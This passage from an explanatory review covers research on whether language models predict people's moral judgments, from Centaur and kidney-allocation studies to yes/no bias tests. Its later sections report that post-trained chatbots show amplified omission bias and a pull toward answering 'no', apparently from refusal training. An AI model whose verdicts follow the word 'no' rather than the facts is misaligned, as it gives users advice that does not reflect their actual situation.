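Psych-101 is a collection of 160 experiments transcribed into plain text. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, which option they chose and what happened next. In many of the experiments, people choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Others test memory, category learning or planning over several steps.

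They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, using a method that leaves the original weights alone. Each layer of a network multiplies its input, *X*, by a table of weights, *W*. Binz and colleagues kept *W* fixed and added a correction:

*Y* = *XW* + α*XL*₁*L*₂

*Y* is the layer's output, α sets the strength of the correction, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the only tables that the training changes. *L*₁ has a row for each input and eight columns, and *L*₂ has eight rows and a column for each output. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, *W* would hold 64 million weights, while *L*₁ and *L*₂ together would hold 128,000. Across the whole model, the added weights came to 0.15% of the original number. The training adjusted them to make the participants' responses more probable, but not the rest of the text. Nearly all of Centaur's knowledge of the world, including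 any about morality, therefore comes from Llama.

Binz and colleagues measured the fit by averaging −ln *p* over all responses, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the response a participant made. A response assigned 80% adds 0.22 to the total and one assigned 20% adds 1.61, so a lower average is better. Guessing at random between two options gives 0.69. After training on 90% of the participants, Centaur averaged 0.44 on the other 10%. Llama averaged 0.58, and a set of specialised psychological models, each made for one kind of task, averaged 0.56. These averages mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the response a person made, compared with 56% for Llama. This is a real improvement, but most of the uncertainty about any one choice remains.

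The 64% that people often quote as Centaur's accuracy comes from a study of four economic games in which participants guessed what either other people or an artificial player would do. Taking the place of a participant, Centaur guessed correctly 64% of the time for human players and 35% for artificial ones. The original participants also found human players easier to predict. Neither percentage measures how often Centaur predicts a moral verdict, and the 64% resembles the similar figure given earlier only by coincidence.

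Binz and colleagues describe Psych-101, the training data, as largely about learning and decision-making, and none of the domains they single out is moral. They kept moral decision-making out of the training and used it as a test, with answers to the Moral Machine project's driverless-car dilemmas. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did, so training on slot machines and memory tasks helped with a moral task. Centaur may not have understood the dilemmas any better, though, because training on any set of experiments could teach a model how consistently people stick to a pattern and how often they answer carelessly, and either lesson would improve its predictions.

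Centaur also did well in other unfamiliar settings. When an experiment replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 against Llama's 0.63. On logic questions based on a law-school entrance test, which the training data also excluded, it scored 1.65 against Llama's 1.92.

### What critics of Centaur found

In most of these tests, Centaur predicted a real participant's next choice from that participant's earlier ones. Simulating a person from the start is harder, because the model must build on its own answers. Binz and colleagues ran three such simulations and were satisfied with the results. In one slot-machine task, Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion. In a task where the player learns which option pays and the payoffs later switch, Centaur predicted a simulated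 learner's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but did far worse when it had to make the choices itself. In a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning, it kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

Some researchers suspected that Centaur hardly uses the description of the experiment. If a participant has pressed the left key nine times running, a program can predict the tenth press without any information about what the keys are for. Two studies in 2025 found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more finely on fourteen smaller models they had trained on Psych-101 in much the same way. They kept the layout of each transcript but replaced what the participant had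 seen, and what had happened after each choice, with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and left them doing worse than chance. So these models do use the content of a task, which partly answers the critics.

The same study gives a reason for caution about moral cases, because the models were not trained on experiments about moral judgment. All fourteen models beat the best untrained model on new participants in familiar experiments. On eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, only three did, although most of the fourteen were also much smaller than that untrained model. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models are trustworthy for the kinds of experiment they were trained on but have not been validated for other kinds.

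Other critics dispute the claim that Centaur tells us about the mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value Psych-101 as a resource but doubt that the model brings a theory of cognition any closer. In Bowers's tests, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is at best a model of behaviour, because it proposes no mechanism for how people make choices.

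A moral adviser does not have to work the way a human mind does, so this last objection would not rule Centaur out as one. But if no one knows why a model's behaviour matches people's, it is unclear whether the match would hold in a new case. This is the difference between moral performance and moral competence, and Schröder and colleagues tested it directly on moral judgments.

### Small changes of wording

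Besides the 30 original scenarios, Schröder and colleagues wrote an altered version of each that kept most of the words and changed the meaning, sometimes by changing a single letter. In total, 374 Americans rated either the originals or the altered versions. So did four models: GPT-3.5, the mini GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur. The instructions warned everyone that some acts would sound bizarre and that the odd words were not mistakes. Some of the average ratings were:

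| Original act | Altered act | People | GPT-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | closing it on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | running on the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | cutting it off to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | campaigning to free rightfully convicted ones | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
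| shielding a partner from falling debris | shielding one's money from it | 3.12 → 0.00 | 4.00 → 3.85 |

The mini GPT-4 condemned a runner for running the marathon. The other models did somewhat better, but all four fell a long way from their near-perfect correlations:

| | Correlation with people, original cases | Correlation with people, altered cases | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
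| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

Centaur's results here are close to Llama's, so its training on ten million human choices made almost no difference. One might expect this, because the training left Llama's own weights unchanged.

Schröder and colleagues explain the failures by saying that language models generalise to text that looks similar, regardless of its meaning. They suspect that the original scenarios, which come from published studies, use phrases that are common in the training data. On this view, Dillion and colleagues' correlation shows how well a model predicts judgments when the wording is familiar, and gives no reason to expect it to do as well when the wording changes.

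The experiment supports the second half of that claim better than the first. About 187 people rated each version, so the human averages are accurate to within roughly a third of a point, and the gaps in the table are too large to be noise. However, Llama and Centaur changed their ratings by more than half as much as people did, which they could not have done if they had ignored meaning entirely. Models may also have treated "shave" as a misprint for "shame", despite the warning, because misprints are common in text on the internet. People are also an imperfect standard in such cases. They rated driving one second out of one's way to collect a friend at 3.01, barely below the 3.14 they gave for driving an hour.

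The age of the models matters more. Three of the four date from 2024 or earlier, and the fourth, Centaur, is one of those three with a small addition. All four had to rate a list of one-sentence cases without reasoning at length first. A current model that reasons before it answers might well take the mosquito into account, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's models would fail. But they show that a model's ratings can correlate with people's at .99 even when the model overlooks the fact that decides the case. A high correlation alone therefore wouldn't show that a newer model is reliable either.

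### Where people disagree

All the comparisons so far use averages or single choices. An average hides disagreement, which is common in the cases that people bring to an adviser. When money replaced the partner, for example, the average rating of shielding it from debris was zero, but the standard deviation was 2.01, so a typical participant was about two points above or below the "human" answer.

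Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, therefore looked at distributional match, or how closely the spread of a model's answers follows that of people's. They collected 22,451 dilemmas from the second half of 2024, along with the replies, from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that had supplied some of Delphi's material. To make it harder for models to recognise the forum, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma in neutral language. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum, and discarded any dilemma it recognised even once. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, each calling the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and giving a reason.

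They put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, and calculated

Δ = |*P*(people say "acceptable") − *P*(model says "acceptable")|

Suppose 18 of 32 commenters think the traveller may skip the flight home. A model that answers "acceptable" all 32 times agrees with the majority, so an ordinary accuracy test would count it as correct. But its Δ is 0.44, because it answers "acceptable" 100% of the time when only 56% of commenters hold that view.

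The best single models, OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, had an average Δ of 0.23 to 0.25. Claude models from 2024 ranged from 0.29 to 0.33. Pooling the answers of all ten models gave 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender did not help. Some gap is unavoidable with samples this small. Two groups of 32 people drawn from the same evenly split crowd would differ by about 0.10 on average, which is less than half the models' gap.

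Δ was also largest where people disagreed most. Models did well on dilemmas where at least 90% of commenters agreed. Where commenters were split nearly evenly, Δ rose to about 0.3 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same answer every time, usually "acceptable". Someone who asked a GPT model about one of these dilemmas would probably have been told that the choice was acceptable, without learning that about half the commenters disagreed.

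Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and people gave. They used a program to identify the values mentioned in each reason, grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values, and had five people check the groups. Models and people shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, compared with 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People more often mentioned inclusion, communication and the welfare of children, among other things. A user who asks a model what is at stake in a quarrel may therefore hear a lot about personal autonomy and less about other concerns, such as how the quarrel affects children.

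Part of the difference could come from comparing 32 people with one model that answers the same question 32 times. People with different histories will mention more things between them, and one person asked that often might seem just as narrow as the model. The narrowness still matters in an adviser, because the person it advises may consult nobody else.

A method called Dynamic Moral Profiling reduced this gap. Software draws a few values at random, weighted by how often people mention them on that topic, and tells the model to judge by those. Repeating this with fresh draws cut the average Δ from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 in the most divided cases. The top ten values' share fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the profiles came from the same commenters whose judgments it then had to match. A gap of 0.05 is smaller than one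 would expect even between two groups of real people of that size. But the result suggests that the models can apply a wider range of values than they normally mention.

Matching the spread of people's judgments would be an odd goal in itself for a moral adviser. A model that randomly told 56% of users to stay at home and the other 44% to fly would have an excellent Δ but would help none of them. A better adviser would tell each user that people disagree about the question and explain why. Russo and colleagues similarly suggest that a single answer could bring together several moral perspectives.

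### Moral foundations

The bias towards autonomy raises the question of whether models' moral judgments differ from people's in a consistent direction. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, examined this using moral foundations theory, which Yu and colleagues used to look inside networks, and added liberty as a sixth foundation. He gave 21 models 116 vignettes from a 2015 study, each describing a breach of one foundation or of a social convention. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In one about authority, a girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample.

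The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing roughly as Americans did. But on average they judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty. In American surveys, liberals typically give more weight to the first three than to the last three, while conservatives weigh all six more equally.

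Kirgis plotted each model's ratings and the American average on a two-dimensional map, using a standard technique that keeps as much of the variation as possible. For almost every company, the more capable models (the larger and newer ones) were further from that average than the smaller and older ones, and put less weight on loyalty and authority. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI stayed closer to the average.

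Kirgis rightly calls the results preliminary. He read the trend off a map of 21 points, the newest models date from early 2025, and the human ratings come from a single survey. Some of the vignettes come from a published set that Dillion and colleagues also used, so the models may have seen them in training. That probably doesn't explain the drift, since a model that had memorised people's ratings would have moved closer to them.

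Post-training is a more likely cause, though Kirgis could not test it. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), a later paper from Binz and other researchers, compared models before and after post-training on Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. Post-training made the models worse at matching human behaviour in every family and size examined. Models trained only to predict text have matched people more closely with each generation, but the loss from post-training has grown. The finding concerns behaviour in psychological experiments in general, so it supports the explanation for moral judgments only indirectly. If the explanation is right, the models people consult are worse guides to public opinion than the same models were before post-training. Developers might accept that, since they train assistants to be helpful and harmless even where a typical person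 would not be.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short questionnaire can predict the advice a model will give. They gave 17 models, including Centaur and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with general statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." Then they asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work, and had GPT-4o judge which moral foundations the advice upheld. If the questionnaire works, a model that scores high on authority should more often advise people against defying their boss.

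The questionnaire scores did not match the advice. They were also unstable. Rewording a statement changed little, but reversing the order of the answer options changed many of the answers. With only 17 models, the study could have missed a modest link between scores and advice, and GPT-4o's own leanings may have influenced the judging. Even so, a questionnaire score is not a reliable description of the advice a model will give, and researchers need to ask for advice to find out how a model advises. Kirgis's vignettes are closer to advice than general statements are, because they describe particular acts, but rating how wrong a stranger was is still different from telling someone what to do.

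### Whose judgments these are

Almost all the people in these comparisons are American, or write in English on the internet. Schröder and colleagues recruited theirs through a website for paid studies, and 270 of the 374 were white. Kirgis's baseline represents the United States. Russo and colleagues used commenters who choose to judge strangers on Reddit, and who are unusual even among Reddit users. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 has a strong bias towards Western, educated and rich populations. The Moral Machine collected judgments from many more people, but only on dilemmas about cars. A high score on these tests is therefore no reason to expect that a model can predict what people in Lagos or Jakarta think about leaving a parent alone. Dillion and colleagues found that the correlation held across ages and genders, but this doesn't show that it holds across countries.

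Within that population, the evidence indicates that language models have been able since 2023 to tell which familiar acts most people consider good or bad. They exaggerate how good or bad the acts are, and the models tested up to 2025 were poor at showing where people disagree. An adviser could still perform one modest task that Lara and Deckers wanted, which is to warn users when most people would disapprove of what they are about to do.

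Predicting a group's moral judgments accurately falls well short of showing that a model gives good advice, even if agreement with people is the right goal. Nobody has polled a group about this traveller's particular situation, including their mother and the number of flights they have already taken. Two people who agree with the majority on most questions may still differ over what they owe their parents. An adviser that serves its user's own values, as Giubilini and Savulescu wanted, has to predict that user's judgments, and a group's average can be a poor guide to them.

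## How well models predict one person's moral judgments

A group's average preference can reveal little about what one of its members would choose. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people, mostly in the United States, which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. In one pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain twenty years, had waited three and had no elderly dependents. Participants saw this pair repeatedly and chose the first patient 52.9% of the time overall, so a program that used only the group's preference to predict their answers would have done little better than chance. Yet most participants had a fairly settled view. On average, participants gave their own more common answer 86.4% of the time, and a program that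 predicted each person's usual answer would have been right about that often.

### Fitting a model to one person's choices

Preference elicitation is the process of learning what people value from their choices. A group at Duke University, with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, has studied it mainly in kidney allocation, where scarcity forces a moral choice. In an early study, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), the group turned people's choices into weights that a program for matching donors and patients could use. They presented this as a proof of concept and did not recommend using the weights in a real exchange.

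In the later studies, each participant sees two patients side by side, with four to eight facts about each, such as years of life gained, dependents, drinks per day before diagnosis and past crimes. A session has 60 pairs. The researchers then look for the weights that best reproduce that person's choices, often with a method called the Bradley–Terry model. With two features, each patient gets a score:

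score = β₁ × (years gained) + β₂ × (child dependents)

and the probability that the person chooses patient A over patient B is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a wider gap gives a more confident prediction. To fit the model, a program adjusts the weights until the model gives the person's actual choices the highest probability it can.

Suppose one participant's choices imply a weight of 0.1 for each year gained and 0.6 for each child (these weights are invented). Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, so A scores 2.0. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two children, so B scores 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2. Then *P*(A) is 0.45, and the model predicts B by a small margin. A second participant gives the same weight to years but only 0.2 to each child. A still scores 2.0, but B now scores 1.4, so *P*(A) is 0.65 and the model predicts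 A.

Models like this predict individual choices well. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to 70% of the choices made by each of 55 people from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, then tested it on the other 30%. A plain weighted sum predicted 90% of the held-out choices in one study and 89% in the other.

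Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant and found that the models of two different people agreed on 73% to 80% of all possible pairs of patients, depending on the study and the type of model. A stranger's priorities therefore predict about three quarters of a person's choices, because in many randomly generated pairs one patient has most of the advantages. Knowing the person's own priorities adds perhaps ten or fifteen points to reach that 90%. The gain is worthwhile, and much of it probably comes from the contested cases, where people want advice.

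A weighted sum can predict choices without describing how anyone makes them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about their kidney choices. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum would miss, such as considering whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Some just counted the features in each patient's favour. Cousins and colleagues therefore built a model that first learns how a person treats each feature and only then adds the results. In one participant's model, the first dependent mattered far more than the second, and years of life gained counted only when the patient had no dependents. It predicted 78% of this person's choices, only slightly better than the plain sum's 76%. But the participant could read the rule and say if it was not what they thought, which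 is hard to do with a list of weights.

But the traveller's decision about whether to fly home doesn't come with a ready-made table of features, and weights learned from choices about kidney patients don't help with decisions about flights.

### How often people reverse their own answers

Boerstler and colleagues ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and slipped the same six pairs into each one, changing the order of the patients and the features so that people would be less likely to notice. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to count. Three of the pairs were meant to be easy, and people gave their usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. On the three divisive pairs, the figure was between 86% and 88%. Only five of the 52 never reversed themselves on any pair. (The percentages flatter people a little. Someone who tossed a coin for each of twenty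 answers would still give the more common one about 59% of the time.)

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer an average of 6% to 20% of the time, and they did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of this inconsistency. On the evenly split pair described at the start, Boerstler and colleagues' participants spent on average 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. People were also less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests they wavered because the choice was close.

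These reversals limit how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose someone chooses patient A 86% of the time. A program that always predicts A will be right 86% of the time, and no program can do better unless it can predict the exceptions. The person's own answer from last week is a less accurate predictor. If the answers vary independently, two of them will match with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%. A program could therefore predict someone's next answer better than their last answer does, even if it contains no moral knowledge that the person lacks.

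Across all six repeated pairs in the larger study, people gave their usual answer 93% of the time. A model that predicts 90% of choices may therefore have little room to improve, though the comparison is rough because those pairs were not a random sample.

People also seemed to change their general priorities. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, two models of the same person agreed on 80% to 85% of all possible pairs, only about five to seven points more than models of two different people. This comparison makes individuals look less consistent than they are, because each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 choices, whereas the models of different people used all their sessions. A better benchmark is an artificial participant who always followed a fixed rule, and whose session models agreed 88% to 90% of the time. Real people fell roughly five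 to nine points short of that, which changes of mind or plain inconsistency could explain.

Keswani and colleagues then measured how instability affects prediction by training small neural networks on each person's choices. One type of network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models both varied a lot than for people who were stable in both. Some gap was inevitable given the ceiling. Less predictably, the unstable group's errors also increased with the number of questions since training. This happened for three of the four sessions used as training data. A profile of someone's values may therefore start to become outdated within days.

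### Which answer should the adviser serve?

Suppose the traveller puts family first on Monday and the climate first on Thursday. An adviser that serves their values should follow the later answer if they changed their mind after more thought, but the earlier one if they were just tired on Thursday. A record of their choices doesn't show which happened. Many of the steadier participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been getting bored with the kidney patient cases. The researchers conclude that adviser-like systems would need people's reasons as well as their choices. In the interviews, four of the 20 participants changed their opinions while explaining them, which supports this conclusion but also means that asking for reasons can alter the judgment it is meant to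 record.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes questioning people repeatedly over a period, so that the system is more likely to learn a deeply held view than a passing one. This helps when a person's answers vary with their mood, but if the person is torn, averaging their answers over ten sessions can produce what looks like a firm preference that they never had.

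Flanigan and Si (2026) analyse this problem mathematically in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. The standard model assumes that a person has a single overall preference and treats wavering as noise. In their model, a person has several priorities that may conflict, with no set way to weigh one against another. People asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers may be unable to give an answer they would stand behind. They may also struggle to choose between sparing an old sandwich and a plastic bag, but because they don't care about either. A forced choice records a preference in both cases. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their priorities.

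They also show that some priorities can't be learned from single cases. For example, a person may want harms not to fall disproportionately on one group, and whether sparing someone fits with that depends on who is spared in other cases. The traveller could easily have a priority like this, such as flying home no more than once a year. Whether that permits a given flight depends on the traveller's other flights. An adviser that asked about only one trip at a time would miss this priority and might treat the resulting answers as inconsistent.

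Active learning, a common technique for choosing questions, picks the one that should reveal the most about a person given their answers so far. These questions tend to be close calls, which people answer least consistently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the technique relies on assumptions that may not hold for moral preferences.

### The OpenAI-funded project at Duke

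In December 2024, TechForge's *OpenAI funds $1 million study on AI and morality at Duke University* reported that OpenAI was funding a project called "Making Moral AI". The ethicist Walter Sinnott-Armstrong leads it with Jana Schaich Borg, and they envisage a "moral GPS" that could guide people's decisions. The project aimed to develop algorithms that predict human moral judgments in medicine, law and business when morally relevant features conflict, according to a Duke press release quoted by eWeek. ForkLog's *OpenAI Backs Research into AI Morality*, citing TechCrunch, said that the project would end in 2025 and that Sinnott-Armstrong had declined to comment on its progress.

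The two stability studies, by Boerstler and colleagues and by Keswani and colleagues, both acknowledge financial support from OpenAI without naming the grant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg co-wrote both. Both studies concern kidneys, so they cover one decision in medicine and nothing in law or business. They focus more on obstacles to a moral GPS than on how to build one, which is some reassurance that the funding did not dictate the findings. In the later paper, Sinnott-Armstrong discloses that he founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

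### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

The company's name comes from a proposal about patients who can no longer speak for themselves. In many countries a relative then decides for them and is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard doctors and lawyers call substituted judgment. Most people leave no written instructions, and instructions often fail to cover the situation that arises. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* notes that estranged family, friends and court-appointed surrogates often do no better than chance at predicting what a patient would choose.

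*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a statistical method that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments, and a model would estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from facts such as age, religion and occupation. Critics objected that this treats patients as typical members of their group and ignores their own reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version for individuals, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would use a language model fine-tuned on material from the patient's own life, such as social media posts. Some of the same philosophers later proposed iSAGE, which would apply the idea to moral advice.

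*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the P4 and proposes a different AI tool. A P4 may be unnecessary for a patient who wrote clearly about ventilators and feeding tubes, and unhelpful for one who posted only holiday photographs, because the model has very little to go on. Most people fall somewhere in between, though, and a model might notice a pattern across twenty years of emails that nobody has time to read. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the P4's proposers accept that some of their critics' concerns have weight but argue that these are not reasons to stop developing it. That seems a fair case for research, but it does not justify trusting a P4 at a bedside, where the only person who could correct a mistaken prediction is unconscious.

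*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) had already described a more modest tool, PrefList. A model learns about the patient while they are well, but uses this information only to choose which questions to ask them. Doctors see the patient's answers, never the model's predictions. A bad model would waste the patient's time on uninformative questions, which is a much smaller harm than choosing the wrong treatment. The same design would suit a moral adviser, whose user can answer its questions.

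### Language models that imitate individuals

A P4 or an iSAGE could work only if a language model can learn what is distinctive about a person from that person's own data. Researchers call a model's imitation of a particular person a digital twin, and much of the testing has used personality questionnaires. A low average error on these can be very misleading. Suppose most people score between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale of agreeableness. A program that answers 3.5 for everybody will rarely be far off, even though it uses no information about the individual.

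*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compared models' predictions about individuals with guesses based on the population or on the model's own default expectations, and looked separately at people with unusually high or low scores. In many set-ups, the models stayed close to those defaults even when they had the person's own writing. GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave the most convincing individual predictions, but only for some traits. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large comparison of digital twins with the people they were meant to copy, reported five systematic distortions.

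Two equally agreeable people can disagree about a moral question such as whether to fly home, so predicting someone's personality is not enough to predict their moral judgments. The kidney studies test moral choices but provide little evidence about language models. Keswani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on all their participants' choices pooled together, and it predicted individuals' choices less well than networks trained on one person at a time. GPT-2 is too old for this result to show much about how well a 2026 model could predict someone's judgments from their letters and diaries.

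A convincing test of a moral twin would ask people the same moral questions twice, some weeks apart, and check whether the twin predicts their second answers better than both the group average and their own first answers do. It should also check whether the twin uses the information it has about the person. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) has a suitable design. Researchers add one sentence to a medical case about the patient's values, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life, and compare the model's recommendation with the one it gives when no preference is stated. In the traveller's case, they could add that the traveller promised their mother they would come.

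## What happens to a model's moral judgments when the question is changed

Adding a promise to the traveller's case tests whether a model's verdict changes when a morally relevant fact does. In the converse test, experimenters change only something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and count how often the verdict changes. Neither test requires knowing the right answer. If a model recommends flying when "fly" is listed first and staying when "stay" is listed first, something other than the facts of the case decided at least one of its answers.

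An adviser has to pass both tests. A program that answered "no" to everything would be unaffected by irrelevant details, but also by relevant ones, such as the news that the traveller's mother had fallen ill. The models that misjudged Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios failed in a similar way.

The method has two complications. Models' answers are partly random, so some verdicts would change even if the question stayed the same. Someone also has to decide which changes to the question are irrelevant. That is itself a moral judgment, and it is harder to make when an old victim replaces a young one than when "(A)" replaces "Case 1".

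### Yes, no and doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared how models and people respond to changes of this kind. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The first of four studies used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, according to the preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. The models were more altruistic than the people when a dilemma set self-interest against the common good. When a dilemma set weighing costs and benefits against following a moral rule, the models usually favoured doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people did. This is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal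 harm allowed by not acting.

A model that simply liked to say "no" would produce the same result, because dilemmas usually ask whether to act. Asking each question both ways separates the two tendencies. In 404 Media's example, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem:

| Question | What "no" amounts to |
|---|---|
| Do you leave the call to help? | staying on the call |
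| Do you stay on the call rather than help? | helping the roommate |

The traveller could ask a model "Should I fly home?" one evening and "Should I stay here instead?" the next. If the model answered "no" both times, it would be recommending opposite things.

A little arithmetic separates a model's opinion from its liking for a word. Let *p*₊ be the probability that it favours acting when that takes a "yes", and *p*₋ the probability that it favours acting when that takes a "no". Then

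stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1  and  pull = *p*₊ − *p*₋

In an invented example, a model says "yes" to flying 20% of the time and "no" to staying 60% of the time. Its stance is −0.2, a mild lean against flying, and its pull is −0.4, a strong tendency to answer "no". Omission bias shows up in the stance and a bias towards "no" in the pull.

The second study by Cheung and colleagues, which had 490 participants in the preprint, replicated the omission bias. Every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so the wording of the question influenced its decision. People did not have this tendency. PsyPost reports that in a further study, which used everyday dilemmas, the models again showed both biases while the human participants did not.

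To find the cause of the biases, the last study compared Llama 3.1 before post-training with the chatbot version of the same model and with Centaur, the Llama-based model that Binz and colleagues trained on human choices. Only the chatbot showed the biases. Since the versions share their early training, this is good evidence that the biases come from turning a text predictor into an assistant. The evidence comes from one model family, though, and does not identify which part of post-training is responsible. Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems the most likely cause, because it gives the model a lot of practice in saying "no".

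### The same test on newer models

The four models are now old. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated the yes/no test on ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. With different reasoning settings, these made 23 set-ups, which gave about 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas. Huang asked whether the model approved of or opposed a course of action, and measured the pull much as above, except that *p* was the probability of favouring the course with the better balance of good and bad consequences.

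The largest pull was −0.91, close to the minimum of −1, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off. A model with this score might choose the cost-benefit course 4% of the time when that means answering "yes" and 95% of the time when it means answering "no". We could learn almost nothing about such a model's moral views from its answers to single yes/no questions.

A model that answers "no" to a yes/no question may be favouring the word itself, its place in the list of options, or the verdict it expresses. Listing "no" first in half the trials isolates the effect of position. For Sonnet 4.5, position accounted for −0.21 of the pull towards "no", and the other −0.70 followed the word wherever it appeared. To separate the word from the verdict, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which one meant agreement. Sonnet 4.5 then had no measurable preference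 for either verdict.

GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, had the opposite problem. Its ordinary yes/no pull was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, so it would have passed the usual test. But with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving of the action or opposing it. Perhaps a tendency to agree and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" had cancelled out in the yes/no test. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern.

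Models from 2026 are therefore still sensitive to the form of the question, but they are no longer reliably biased towards "no". Every set-up had at least one pull statistically distinguishable from zero. With so many comparisons, some of the small pulls could be due to chance, though those of −0.70 and +0.42 could not. Neither newer nor larger models were reliably better. Claude Opus 5 had only small pulls when it reasoned at the maximum setting, but several larger ones when it did not reason. Huang's dilemmas were not designed to separate acting from not acting, so the study does not show whether newer models still have an exaggerated omission bias.

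One of Huang's results is encouraging for the use of models as advisers. When models gave a decision in free text and a second model classified it, the decisions agreed well with ratings the first model had given on numerical scales (a median correlation of .87 across set-ups). The models' judgments seem to be fairly stable but distorted by a yes/no format. This should help people who consult chatbots, since chatbots mostly answer in paragraphs. But the prompt in Huang's free-text test described both courses of action side by side, while the traveller is more likely to type "Should I fly home?", which mentions only one.

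### Labels and the order of the options

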